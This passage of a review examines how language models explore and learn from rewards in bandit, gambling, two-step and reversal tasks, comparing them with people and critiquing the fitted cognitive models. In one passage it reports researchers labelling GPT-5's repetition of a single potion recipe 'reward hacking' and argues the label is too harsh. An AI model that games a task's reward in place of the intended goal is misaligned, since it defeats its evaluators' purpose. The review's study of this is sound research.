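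More recent models can be just as reluctant to look elsewhere if they have to answer immediately. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model play a space explorer who looks for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in each condition and had to answer with a single token, so it could not write any reasoning. In one condition both planets paid 25% of the time. In the other, X paid 75% of the time and Y 25%. These are the results with the least randomness in the models' output:

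| | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Equal planets* | | | |
| Switched after a loss | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Games with at least 80% of choices on one planet | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| *Unequal planets* | | | |
| Switched after a loss | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Chose the better planet | 95% | 98% | 96% |

The models almost always began with X, the option named first in the prompt. They tended to stay with X if it paid early on, and to stay with Y if they moved to it. Gemini chose X in 61% of all rounds, but that share varied so much between games (a standard deviation of 44 percentage points) that most games must have been nearly all X or nearly all Y. People in an earlier experiment also split their choices about evenly overall, but with a standard deviation of only 18 points.

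Making Gemini's output more random did not produce useful exploration. At the most random setting with unequal planets, it switched after 51% of losses but also after 32% of wins, and its average score fell from 74 points to 50. Invalid answers, which Wang and colleagues blame for the fall, made up about 2% of the total and so could have lowered the average by only about two points.

Fitting the Rescorla-Wagner and softmax equations to the models' choices offers an explanation for their stubbornness. Learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 for equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 for unequal ones. The inverse temperature was almost exactly 5 in nearly every case. On this account, the models change their estimates slowly and almost always take the option with the higher estimate, so a little early luck can determine which option they favour for the whole game.

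The researchers capped the inverse temperature at 5, so an estimate of 5 shows only that the best value is probably higher. The fitted equations also can't reproduce the models' behaviour. Suppose a model has settled on one of the equal planets, which it values at about 0.25, and has never tried the other, which it values at 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, the softmax rule gives a 22% chance of switching, yet DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses. Something else probably kept them from switching, perhaps the tendency of language models to repeat what is already in the text. The low learning rates are hard to interpret without a term for habit, which Wang and colleagues suggest adding in future work.

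The experiment also doesn't show how much reward a model loses when the option it usually tries first is the worse one. In the version with unequal planets, the better planet was always X, where the models started anyway. When the planets were equally rewarding, staying with one did not lower the average reward.

### Beating people at the Iowa Gambling Task

Despite these results, models can do well at a game that requires learning from payoffs. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the Iowa Gambling Task, a well-known test of learning under uncertainty, and all five did better than people.

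In their version, the player opens one of four treasure chests in each of 80 rounds. Every chest gives a reward and sometimes also a penalty. Chests A and B give larger rewards than C and D, but they earn the player less in the long run because their penalties are much heavier. Penalties are rarer in B and D than in A and C.

The human players were 120 people with an average age of about 20, tested at universities in Xi'an, China. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a brief reason before each choice. The other two models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are built for extended reasoning. The score was the share of choices from the good chests minus the share from the bad ones, and the models' average lead over people ranged from 1.1 standard deviations for GPT-4o to 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1. The table shows their choices in the last ten rounds and a fitted measure of memory:

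| | Chose C | Chose D | C or D | Estimate kept each round | Influence left after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 62% | 0.71 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 71% | 0.86 | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 97% | 0.94 | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 97% | 0.99 | 88% |
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 96% | 0.90 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 97% | 0.98 | 80% |

Li and colleagues call the memory parameter a learning rate, but it differs from the learning rate in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In their equation, the player multiplies its old estimate of each chest by this number in every round, then adds the latest outcome to the estimate of the chest it opened. A value near 1 means old outcomes still count almost fully. Their equation and estimates imply that models weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly than people did, although they write the opposite.

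The fit suggests that the human scores also reflect a lower sensitivity to the size of an outcome, estimated at 0.32 for people and 0.82 to 0.95 for the models. At 0.32, a penalty ten times as large counts as only about twice as bad, compared with seven to nine times as bad at the models' values. A player with sensitivity this low will underrate the danger of chests A and B. Most of the models also gave losses more weight relative to gains than people did.

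Much of the models' advantage in memory may come from the prompt, which listed every earlier choice and its outcome. The people saw the result of each round but had to remember the earlier ones. Recognising the task may also have helped the models. Li and colleagues changed the cover story and the payoffs but kept the task's usual hint that some options are worse than others and that a player can still win by avoiding them.

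Chests C and D pay equally well in the long run, and people chose them about equally often, but Claude strongly preferred D and o4-mini strongly preferred C. The researchers rotated the order of the options, so position can't explain these preferences. Chance can't explain them either, because a model that settled on whichever good chest it found first would choose each about equally often over many games. The models seem to have differed consistently in how they responded to rare and frequent penalties.

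A study with a much larger human sample also found that models can do well, but it did not confirm the earlier finding about memory. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, compared 1,763 Chinese undergraduates with DeepSeek-V3 and two GLM models. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview won more than the students on average, but not significantly more than the 48 students with the highest winnings, whose success was partly luck. The researchers left out the GLM models' runs without step-by-step prompting, because in those runs the models repeated choices without adapting. People retained past outcomes better than the language models did in this study, which used a different cognitive model. In both studies, models chose more consistently than people in general and were more sensitive to the size of outcomes.

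### How poor explorers can score well

A player can do well at the Iowa task without exploring much, because there are only four chests, their outcomes differ greatly, and nothing changes during the game. Once a few tries have revealed a good chest, sticking with that chest helps.

Even in a harder task, a short game can hide bad exploration. For example, one of five buttons might give a point 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. A stubborn player that immediately settles on the best button in half its games and on a worse one in the other half would average 50 points over 100 rounds. A careful player that spends 50 rounds on the worse buttons before settling on the best would also average 50. Over 1,000 rounds, however, the stubborn player would average 500 points and the careful one 590.

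Krishnamurthy and colleagues scored rewards on a scale from 0, for always pressing a worse button, to 1, for always pressing the best. The plain prompt led GPT-4 to abandon the best button in half its games, yet its median score after 100 rounds was 0.63. With the prompt that made it explore adequately, the median was only 0.47, the same as for Thompson sampling. But in 500-round games with the plain prompt, GPT-4 earned much less than the standard algorithms. In an easier version with four buttons, where the best gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%, GPT-4 mostly behaved like the greedy algorithm and earned high rewards.

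A high score in a short or easy game is therefore weak evidence of good exploration. Researchers get better evidence from long games, from games in which the best option changes, and from checking whether a player still tries options it has neglected.

### When the payoffs drift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used a stable bandit task and a drifting one, with human data for each. In the stable task, 45 people had played games of ten rounds with two machines. In the drifting task, 31 people had played 300 rounds with four machines whose average payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. The averages then changed randomly from round to round while tending towards 50, so the machine that started best soon lost its lead.

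GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played with and without an invitation to "think out loud". Among the models with extended reasoning, o3-mini ran at low and high effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned. Zhang and colleagues fitted each player's choices with a softmax rule in which an option's appeal is

appeal = estimated payoff + φ × uncertainty + a bonus if the player chose it last time

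The inverse temperature measures random exploration, and φ measures directed exploration. Suppose one machine has an estimated payoff of 60 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 55 with an uncertainty of 9. If φ is 0.9, roughly the value for people in the drifting task, the machines' appeals (estimated payoff plus φ times uncertainty) are 61.8 and 63.1, so the player favours the less familiar machine. If φ is −0.9, the appeals are 58.2 and 46.9, so the player favours the more familiar one.

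In the stable task, the players' total regret differed by only about as much as one bad choice would add, but they explored differently. Models that answered directly chose more randomly than people and showed less directed exploration. Writing out their reasoning generally brought models closer to people on both measures. At high effort, o3-mini showed more directed and less random exploration than people. When the researchers extended the games to 300 rounds, models with advanced reasoning had about as little regret as UCB. So at least some reasoning models can explore well when rewards are stable, without the summaries that GPT-4 needed.

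Another analysis in the same study, however, suggests that o3-mini settled too early. It measures how quickly a player's exploration of a machine declines with experience of that machine. The two findings are compatible if o3-mini deliberately tests an unfamiliar machine at the start but soon stops.

The drifting task separated people, models and algorithms more clearly. People had the lowest regret, ahead of UCB and Thompson sampling, whose standard forms assume that payoffs stay fixed. Models that answered directly did much worse than people. Reasoning greatly reduced regret, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level and beat the standard algorithms. Yet even the reasoning models showed almost no directed exploration. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, φ was negative even when they wrote out their reasoning.

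A player can do fairly well in this game without directed exploration, because a favourite machine whose payoffs fall will eventually look worse than the others. But such a player will miss a neglected machine that has improved while the favourite still pays reasonably well. The models tended to choose the apparently best machine most consistently around round 50 and less consistently later, as UCB did, while people explored at a steadier rate. The models' pattern is what one would expect from a player that assumes payoffs are fixed until evidence against that builds up.

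The prompt may have encouraged the assumption. It included the phrase "uncertain rewards over time" but did not specify that the averages would change. It also described the model as "a real human agent", which could have led it to imitate a person instead of playing as well as it could. Each version of a model played the drifting game only 15 times, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

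### Choosing what to learn

In all these games, the instructions tell the player to earn as much as possible. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) removed that instruction in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* to see what players would choose to pursue. In their alchemy game, the player picks one of six potions to brew and then guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The only reward is seeing the flask fill. After a short practice, players had 144 free attempts, followed by a surprise test on all the recipes.

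The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each model. GPT-5 ran at minimal reasoning effort. In separate runs, some models worked step by step in at most 100 words. The last column of the table shows how varied the potion choices were, from 0 if only one potion was chosen to 1.79 if all six were chosen equally often.

| | Successful attempts | Correct in surprise test | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
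| People | 40% | 64% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5, step by step | 99% | 32% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 32B, step by step | 85% | 38% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept brewing the same potion. Molinaro and colleagues call this "reward hacking", which seems too harsh because nobody had asked the players to learn all the recipes. A player who thinks the aim is to fill flasks has no reason to risk an empty one. The result still shows that people and GPT-5 behave differently when left to choose. Working step by step made GPT-5 more successful but didn't make its choices more varied, though it did broaden Qwen's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is built to reason before answering, learned nearly every recipe without being asked to.

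Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous attempt in 93% of cases, although it rarely found the recipe. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game, its success rate rose from 7% to 45%, so its poor result depended heavily on the cover story.

Molinaro and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 play the original game through its web page, at medium reasoning effort. It succeeded in only 27% of attempts and often repeated a potion and its ingredients after they had failed. Besides making choices, it had to read and operate the screen, which may have caused some of the failures.

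In a second game, players chose their own goals while the payoffs changed. They filled a fishing net with one kind of animal, and the number of each kind on offer drifted and sometimes jumped. Switching to another kind meant losing the catch so far. On a scale where 0 means switching at the best moment, positive values mean switching too late and negative values too early, the average was 3.2 for people, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.6 for GPT-5 and −1.7 for Centaur. People and Gemini each filled about 39 nets, GPT-5 about 37 and Centaur only 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice of animal in only ten of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The order of the offers changed at random each round, so in this game a preference for the first option on the list can't explain Claude's persistence.

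## Are language models biased in what they learn from rewards?

A player can try every option many times and still misjudge the rewards in systematic ways. Psychologists have found two such biases in people. In *relative valuation*, people remember how an option compared with the one beside it. In *asymmetric updating*, people change their estimates more after a good surprise than after an equally large bad one. Experiments published in 2024 reported both biases in language models. However, those models are now obsolete and had to answer without reasoning, and later work has made the asymmetry harder to interpret.

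### Choosing $18 over $21

Suppose slot machine E pays about $18 and always appears next to a machine that pays about $15. Machine A pays about $21 but always appears next to one that pays about $24. A player who remembers only which machine was better in each pair will rate E above A. This does no harm while the pairs stay the same, but if the player then has to choose between E and A, it will pick E and earn about $3 less than A would have paid.

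An experiment to detect this bias therefore has two parts. In the learning phase, the player chooses between machines in fixed pairs and sees what the machines pay. In the *transfer test*, the player chooses between machines in new combinations, without feedback. In such tests, people often prefer the machine that was better in its original pair, in one case even over a machine that paid $15 more on average.

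In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) ran the test with eight machines, whose average payoffs ranged from $15 to $36 in steps of $3. Each of the four pairs came up five times, and the prompt listed the outcomes of both machines in every earlier round. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B learned too little in this phase to be worth analysing further. By the fifth round, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine 99% of the time and Llama 2 70B chose it 82% of the time.

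In the transfer test, GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose machines like E over machines like A, but only when the difference was $3. Llama 2 70B showed no significant bias. Changing the prompt made a large difference to both:

- When each line of the history stated how much more or less one machine had paid than the other, both models became strongly biased. Llama 2 70B chose a $33 machine over an $18 one in only six of 30 games.
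- When the history listed each outcome on its own line, without round numbers, GPT-4 Turbo's bias almost disappeared. Llama's choices changed little.
- When the prompt asked for an estimate of each machine's payoff before the choice, both models chose almost perfectly. People given the same instruction improved but kept some of the bias.

The last result suggests that the models could work out the averages but didn't rely on them when they had to answer at once.

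### Five tasks and a fitted model

A larger study followed, first released in 2024 as *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*. The journal version, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), reports 1,200 runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers told the models not to explain their choices and used two versions of the prompt, a standard one and one that spelled out the comparison between the outcomes in each round.

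Spelling out the comparison raised accuracy in the learning phase from 75% to 82% but lowered it in the transfer test from 77% to 73%. The table shows how often the models chose the option that had usually done better than its neighbours, and how often a player who knew the true averages would have done so:

| Task | Ideal player | Standard prompt | Comparisons stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses of €0.10 or €1 | 63% | 64% | 78% |
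| One point, with a chance of 10% to 90% | 75% | 74% | 79% |
| Steady payoffs of $15 to $36 | 63% | 72% | 93% |
| Pairs and triplets paying $14 to $86 | 97% | 81% | 94% |
| Usual winner may have the lower average | 50% | 58% | 72% |

With the standard prompt, the bias was significant only in the third and fifth tasks. When the prompt stated comparisons, the bias was significant in every task except the fourth. That task could not have revealed the bias, because the option with the better record was never the worse choice.

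Hayes and colleagues explain these choices with a cognitive model in which the player learns from a mixture of two values:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute value places an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 across all the payoffs seen so far. The relative value uses only the payoffs in the current round, so in a pair the better outcome gets 1 and the worse gets 0, however small the difference. The player then updates its estimates with the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

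On a scale from $15 to $36, machine E's $18 has an absolute value of 0.14 and machine A's $21 has an absolute value of 0.29. E won its pair and A lost its pair, so their relative values are 1 and 0. If ω, the weight on relative value, is 0.109, the average fitted for the standard prompt, E is worth 0.24 and A is worth 0.25, so the player narrowly prefers A. If ω is 0.257, the average when the prompt stated the comparisons, E is worth 0.36 and A is worth 0.21. A fairly small weight on relative value can therefore reverse a choice between similar options. Preferring $18 to $33 would require ω above 0.41, yet every model except GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred the $18 machine when the prompt stated the comparisons.

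GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest bias overall, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that the bias may grow with a model's ability. But GPT-4 Turbo also had the highest transfer accuracy, at 85%, and random errors can hide a bias in weaker models. A model that chose at random would pick the option with the better record half the time, which is below the ideal rate in most of the tasks. Stronger evidence of bias comes from a version with only two pairs, in which GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine over the $18 one only once in 57 games.

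The bias can appear in models that haven't been trained as assistants. Gemma 7B, a base model, chose the option with the better record 61% of the time with the standard prompt, close to the ideal 62.5%, but 91% of the time when comparisons were stated.

### Learning more from wins than from losses

To measure asymmetric updating, researchers use a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule with separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) did this with Claude 1.3 in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. Claude had to name a slot machine without writing out any reasoning. In the first task, it made 96 visits to four casinos, each with two machines. The average fitted learning rates were 0.87 for positive errors and 0.10 for negative ones.

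If a machine pays 1 or nothing and its estimated payout is 0.5, a win at these learning rates raises the estimate by 0.87 × 0.5, to 0.94. A loss then lowers it by 0.10 × 0.94, to 0.84. It would take six losses in a row after the win to bring the estimate below 0.5. With a rate of 0.3 for both kinds of error, one win and one loss would take the estimate to 0.65 and then 0.46. People who did the same task also learned more from good surprises than from bad ones, but the difference was smaller.

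In the second task, the prompt sometimes also reported what the machine Claude had not chosen would have paid. The asymmetry reversed for that machine, with bad news having more effect than good news. For both machines, evidence that supported Claude's choice therefore had more effect than evidence against it. Psychologists call this pattern *confirmation bias*, and people show it in the corresponding experiment.

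The third task mixed Claude's own choices with lines reporting that "someone else played" a machine. The fitted learning rates were 0.35 and 0.08 for Claude's choices. A single rate best described the data for the other player's choices, so the asymmetry disappeared. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on agency, meaning whether the prompt presents the model as the one choosing.

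Besides the change in wording, the other player's winnings didn't count towards Claude's total, and that player tried both machines equally often. The winnings alone probably don't explain the result, because the unchosen machine's payoffs didn't count in the second task either, and there the asymmetry reversed instead of disappearing. Habit is a more serious alternative. The equations Schubert and colleagues describe have no term for it, so a tendency to stay with a machine after a loss could look like a failure to learn from losses, and that habit wouldn't necessarily extend to someone else's choices. They acknowledge that some other process could be producing the pattern.

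Hayes and colleagues found confirmation bias in their four models too. With the standard prompt, the average learning rate was 0.49 for outcomes that supported the current choice and 0.16 for those that went against it. This bias can look like relative valuation. In their task with one-point prizes, one pair of machines won 10% and 40% of the time and the other pair won 60% and 90%. If a player always chooses the better machine in each pair and learns at these rates, its estimate for the 40% machine will settle around 0.68, because wins count more than losses on a chosen machine. The reverse holds for an unchosen machine, so its estimate for the 60% machine will settle around 0.32. The player will then prefer the 40% machine to the 60% machine without having compared any payoffs. This can't happen in the $15 to $36 task, where payoffs are steady, so that task gives much better evidence of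 relative valuation.

### Can asymmetric updating be optimal?

Schubert and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may be rational. Earlier simulations by other researchers had shown that players with unequal learning rates can earn more than players with equal ones, but those simulations compared only a narrow family of learning rules. To look for the best strategy without specifying a rule, Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to earn as much as possible on randomly generated versions of the three tasks. Such training is known to produce nearly Bayes-optimal players. The trained networks beat both Claude and people, and the networks' fitted learning rates showed the same three effects. Schubert and colleagues argue that if near-optimal players update asymmetrically, doing so is rational in these tasks.

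Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, tested the method behind this argument by applying it to a simulated player known to be unbiased. The player is a Bayesian oracle whose estimate for a machine is (wins + 1) / (tries + 2). This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate that falls with experience:

learning rate = 1 / (previous tries + 3)

A first win moves the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, a third of the way to 1. A loss on the next try moves it back to 1/2, a quarter of the way from 2/3 to 0. Wins and losses get equal weight, but each new result gets less weight than the one before.

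When Godara fitted constant learning rates to this unbiased player's choices, the fit still showed a bias towards better-than-expected results for the chosen option and worse-than-expected results for the other. The player switches less and less often because new results hardly change its estimates. A model whose learning rates can't fall can also produce infrequent switching by giving little weight to evidence against the current choice.

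This undermines the case for optimality, because the trained networks may have updated symmetrically at a falling rate. The experiment would then show only that good players look asymmetric when researchers fit these equations to them. Claude's asymmetry could be partly an artefact for the same reason. Godara does not conclude that people are unbiased. In a reanalysis of human choices, the Bayesian model described most participants best after a penalty for complexity, but the most flexible biased model fitted more closely without the penalty. A convincing test on language models would need equations that allow for both habit and a falling learning rate.

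A true asymmetry with constant rates can help or hurt, depending on the payoffs. If a player learns four times as fast from wins as from losses, its estimate for a machine that wins with probability p will settle around 4p / (1 + 3p). For one pair of machines used by Schubert and colleagues, which won 10% and 40% of the time, the estimates would be 0.31 and 0.73. These are further apart than the true rates, which makes the better machine easier to pick out. For their other pair, which won 60% and 90% of the time, the estimates would be 0.86 and 0.97, much closer together than the true rates. Such a player should also do badly when a good option turns bad, because it will be slow to learn from the losses.

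### Newer models in a changing task

Wang, Ward and Zhang had found low learning rates and rigid choices in stable bandits. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (2026), they tested newer models on a task where the better option changes. A space explorer chooses between two planets for 250 rounds, gaining or losing 100 coins each time. The chance of a gain is 80% on one planet and 20% on the other, or 50% on both. These odds change repeatedly, and the prompt includes a warning that they may. Each model had to answer with one letter. The DeepSeek model ran in its non-reasoning mode, but Wang and colleagues do not specify whether Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 could reason before answering.

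They fitted two cognitive models. In one, an outcome changes only the estimate for the chosen planet. In the other, it also moves the estimate for the other planet in the opposite direction. These are the results when the order of the changes was random, with human data from earlier research:

| | Switched after a loss | Rounds won | Gain and loss rates, chosen planet only | Gain and loss rates, both planets |
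|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 137 | 0.94, 0.76 | 0.98, 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 118 | 0.14, 0.03 | 0.52, 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 136 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.38, 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 131 | 0.18, 0.11 | 0.26, 0.09 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 learned more from gains than from losses in both fits. Gemini's asymmetry appeared in only one fit, so it may result from the equations used in that fit. Neither fit includes a term for habit, which was also missing from an earlier study by the same researchers. Leaving it out could distort the estimates.

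A model that switches less often than people can still do almost as well. Even the better planet causes a loss in one round out of five, so a loss is not always a reason to switch. Gemini switched less than half as often as people did after a loss, yet won almost as many rounds. Losses had almost no effect on DeepSeek's choices, and this clearly hurt its performance. It won only 84 rounds when the odds changed in a fixed order, compared with 126 for Gemini and 120 for GPT-5.2.

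Learning rates are also meaningful only if a model's choices depend on the rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models records of earlier attempts at four benchmarks, with a reward for each attempt. Flipping, randomising or removing the rewards hardly changed how much the models improved. GPT-4 Turbo must have used the rewards in the slot-machine tasks, because the machines were labelled with random letters and only the payoffs could reveal the better one. Still, the benchmark results are a reason to check that changing the rewards changes a model's choices before fitting a learning rate.

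Models also do not favour good news in general. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that evidence of a patient getting worse changed models' risk estimates more than equally strong evidence of improvement. The evidence did not concern the models' own choices, and caution about missing an illness could explain the result.

### The missing tests of reasoning models

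No one appears to have published a replication of the relative-valuation experiments with newer models or with any reasoning model, or to have repeated the three tasks of Schubert and colleagues with extended reasoning. The closest evidence comes from a card-sorting game in which the correct rule changes without warning. Li and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less sensitive to reward than people and more sensitive to punishment, while o4-mini, another reasoning model, was more sensitive to both. These results give no sign of a shared bias towards good news, but the game's feedback is never random, so a single "incorrect" is far more informative than one loss on a slot machine.

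Indirect evidence suggests that reasoning could weaken relative valuation. Asking GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B to estimate payoffs first removed it, and a reasoning model can do this unprompted. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models made similar risky choices whether the prompt stated the odds or listed past outcomes, while conversational models often chose differently. The reasoning models were also insensitive to whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or losses. However, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same four families on 30 tests of other cognitive biases and found that the reasoning model was not less biased in any family.

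## Do language models learn how a task works, or only which choices paid?

Besides learning how much reward each choice brings, a player may learn what each choice leads to, or recognise that the rules have changed. Psychologists test for this knowledge mainly with two kinds of task. The two-step task, which Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3, separates model-free from model-based learning. Reversal tasks test whether a player who discovers one change in the rules works out the others.

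### Treasure on the wrong planet

In the usual version of the two-step task, spaceship X flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet 30% of the time. Spaceship Y does the reverse. After landing, the player trades with one of two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure drift slowly over the game.

Suppose the player values both ships and both planets at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.4. The player takes X, lands on the blue planet against the odds, and gets treasure. A model-free learner credits the ship. The value of X rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, Y stays at 0.5, and the player takes X again. A model-based learner credits the blue planet, whose value rises to 0.7, and then works out where each ship is likely to go:

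value of X = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

value of Y = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

This player switches to Y, although Y has just earned nothing. Only the unusual flights separate the two kinds of learner:

| Flight | Result | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual planet | Treasure | Repeats | Repeats |
| Usual planet | Nothing | Switches | Switches |
| Other planet | Treasure | Repeats | Switches |
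| Other planet | Nothing | Switches | Repeats |

People typically do some of both, so the standard cognitive model takes a weighted average of the two values. In this example, the average is higher for Y only if the planned value has a weight above 0.71. A player who stays with X may therefore still rely heavily on planning.

A language model could also produce the planner's pattern without planning. Psychologists have used this task since 2011, and their papers explain which choices indicate planning. A model trained on those papers could apply the last column of the table as a rule. The instructions can also reveal the strategy. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reminded models to pick the ship most likely to reach the planet of the alien they wanted. No published experiment seems to have measured how much the papers or the instructions contribute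 to the pattern. The possibility that models produce it without planning is worth taking seriously, because GPT-3's planner-like pattern only partly persisted when Binz and Schulz changed the cover story.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes another test, *outcome devaluation*. The experimenter trains a player to take an action that produces an outcome, then makes the outcome worthless. A player who acts to get the outcome stops, while one acting from habit continues. With a language model, the experimenter can set the reward to zero in a separate phase without comment, or announce that it is now worthless. The announcement is a weaker test, because a model that stops may just be following a hint. The paper also warns that simple tasks like this have many possible solutions, so behaviour alone reveals little about the process behind it.

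### Models playing for themselves

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 8B and 70B play a simplified two-step task. Going left or right led to an "Apple" or an "Orange" state, where a second choice of left or right earned a reward. The models chose without writing out their reasoning. Each model played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each game. The 70B model often found the best sequence, while the 8B model stayed near chance.

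The first choice never earned a reward, so a learner that cared only about immediate rewards would have no reason to prefer either direction. The 70B model's choices fitted *Q-learning* better than they fitted that kind of learner. Q-learning passes the value of the second choice back to the first, so a player can learn that going left is good because of what comes later. It is still model-free, since the player never needs to know where "left" leads. Each move in this task also always led to the same place, so there were no unusual transitions to show whether Llama was planning.

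A short game has few unusual flights even when the transitions vary. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) included the *CogBench* version in its tests of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with extended reasoning on and off. The models played one session of about 25 rounds. If three flights in ten are unusual, a session has seven or eight of them, so one or two different choices could noticeably change a model's score for planning.

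### A good fit from an answer sheet

Da Pelo and colleagues used the two-step task to challenge the common inference that a model that predicts people's choices well must decide as people do. Their main target was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on human choices. They asked whether general-purpose models could predict the choices about as well without that training.

They gave five models a file describing the task's rewards, from which a retrieval program added the relevant part to each prompt. The models had to answer with a letter, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 reason before answering by design. Each model answered 150 times for each of 300 human decisions, and the share of answers matching the person's choice served as the model's probability for that choice. The score is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better. The last column converts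 it back into a typical probability:

| | Score | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with file | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with file | 0.55 | 58% |
| GPT-4o with file | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with file | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with file | 0.58 | 56% |
| Standard cognitive model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 53% |
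| *Tossing a coin* | 0.69 | 50% |

The difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant in an approximate test. All five models beat the standard cognitive model, which describes a mixture of planning and repetition. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good fit shows that a system can produce similar choices, not that it produces them in a similar way. They call inferring a similar process from similar choices the *ascription fallacy*.

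The comparison with Centaur is less fair than it looks in the table. The file listed where each ship would land and what reward each alien would give in every round, and the models had instructions to base their choices on it. A person has to learn these things by playing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current round's rewards from the file, the scores of Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1 rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about what tossing a coin would score. The probabilities are also uncertain because the models ran at temperature 0, so the variation between answers had to come from inconsistencies in the hosted services.

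The experiment therefore doesn't show that general-purpose models can match Centaur under the same conditions. It does support the point about mechanism, perhaps more strongly than Da Pelo and colleagues intended, because a system that could look up the payoffs in advance didn't need to learn or plan, yet still scored better than a cognitive model of human learning.

After seeing an example of activity across 14 brain regions, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced activity patterns that had an average correlation of 0.93 with those of people doing the task. But the values were often much too large or too small, and the model may have been mostly repeating the example.

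They also argue against Centaur using a scorecard based on theories of human learning. Centaur scores 0.96 out of 1 for matching human behaviour on this task but only 0.17 for its structure. It loses points because its weights don't change during the game, its memory has no human-like limit, and it has no explicit component for planning. This is good evidence that Centaur is built differently from a brain, but weaker evidence about what it computes. A network can update a value in its activations while its weights stay fixed, and it could combine transition probabilities with rewards without a separate component for that.

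### When the rules reverse

In a reversal task, the better option becomes the worse one without warning. In the simplest version, one option always gives a reward and the other never does, so a single missing reward proves that the options have swapped. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), people switched after 96% of unrewarded choices in such a task, and macaques after 71%.

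If two options pay 80% and 20% of the time, one loss on the better option could be chance or a sign that the two have swapped. A loss is four times as likely after a swap, so a player who thought there was a 5% chance of a swap should now think 17%. A second loss in a row raises this to 46% and a third to 77%. A sensible player may therefore wait for several losses before switching.

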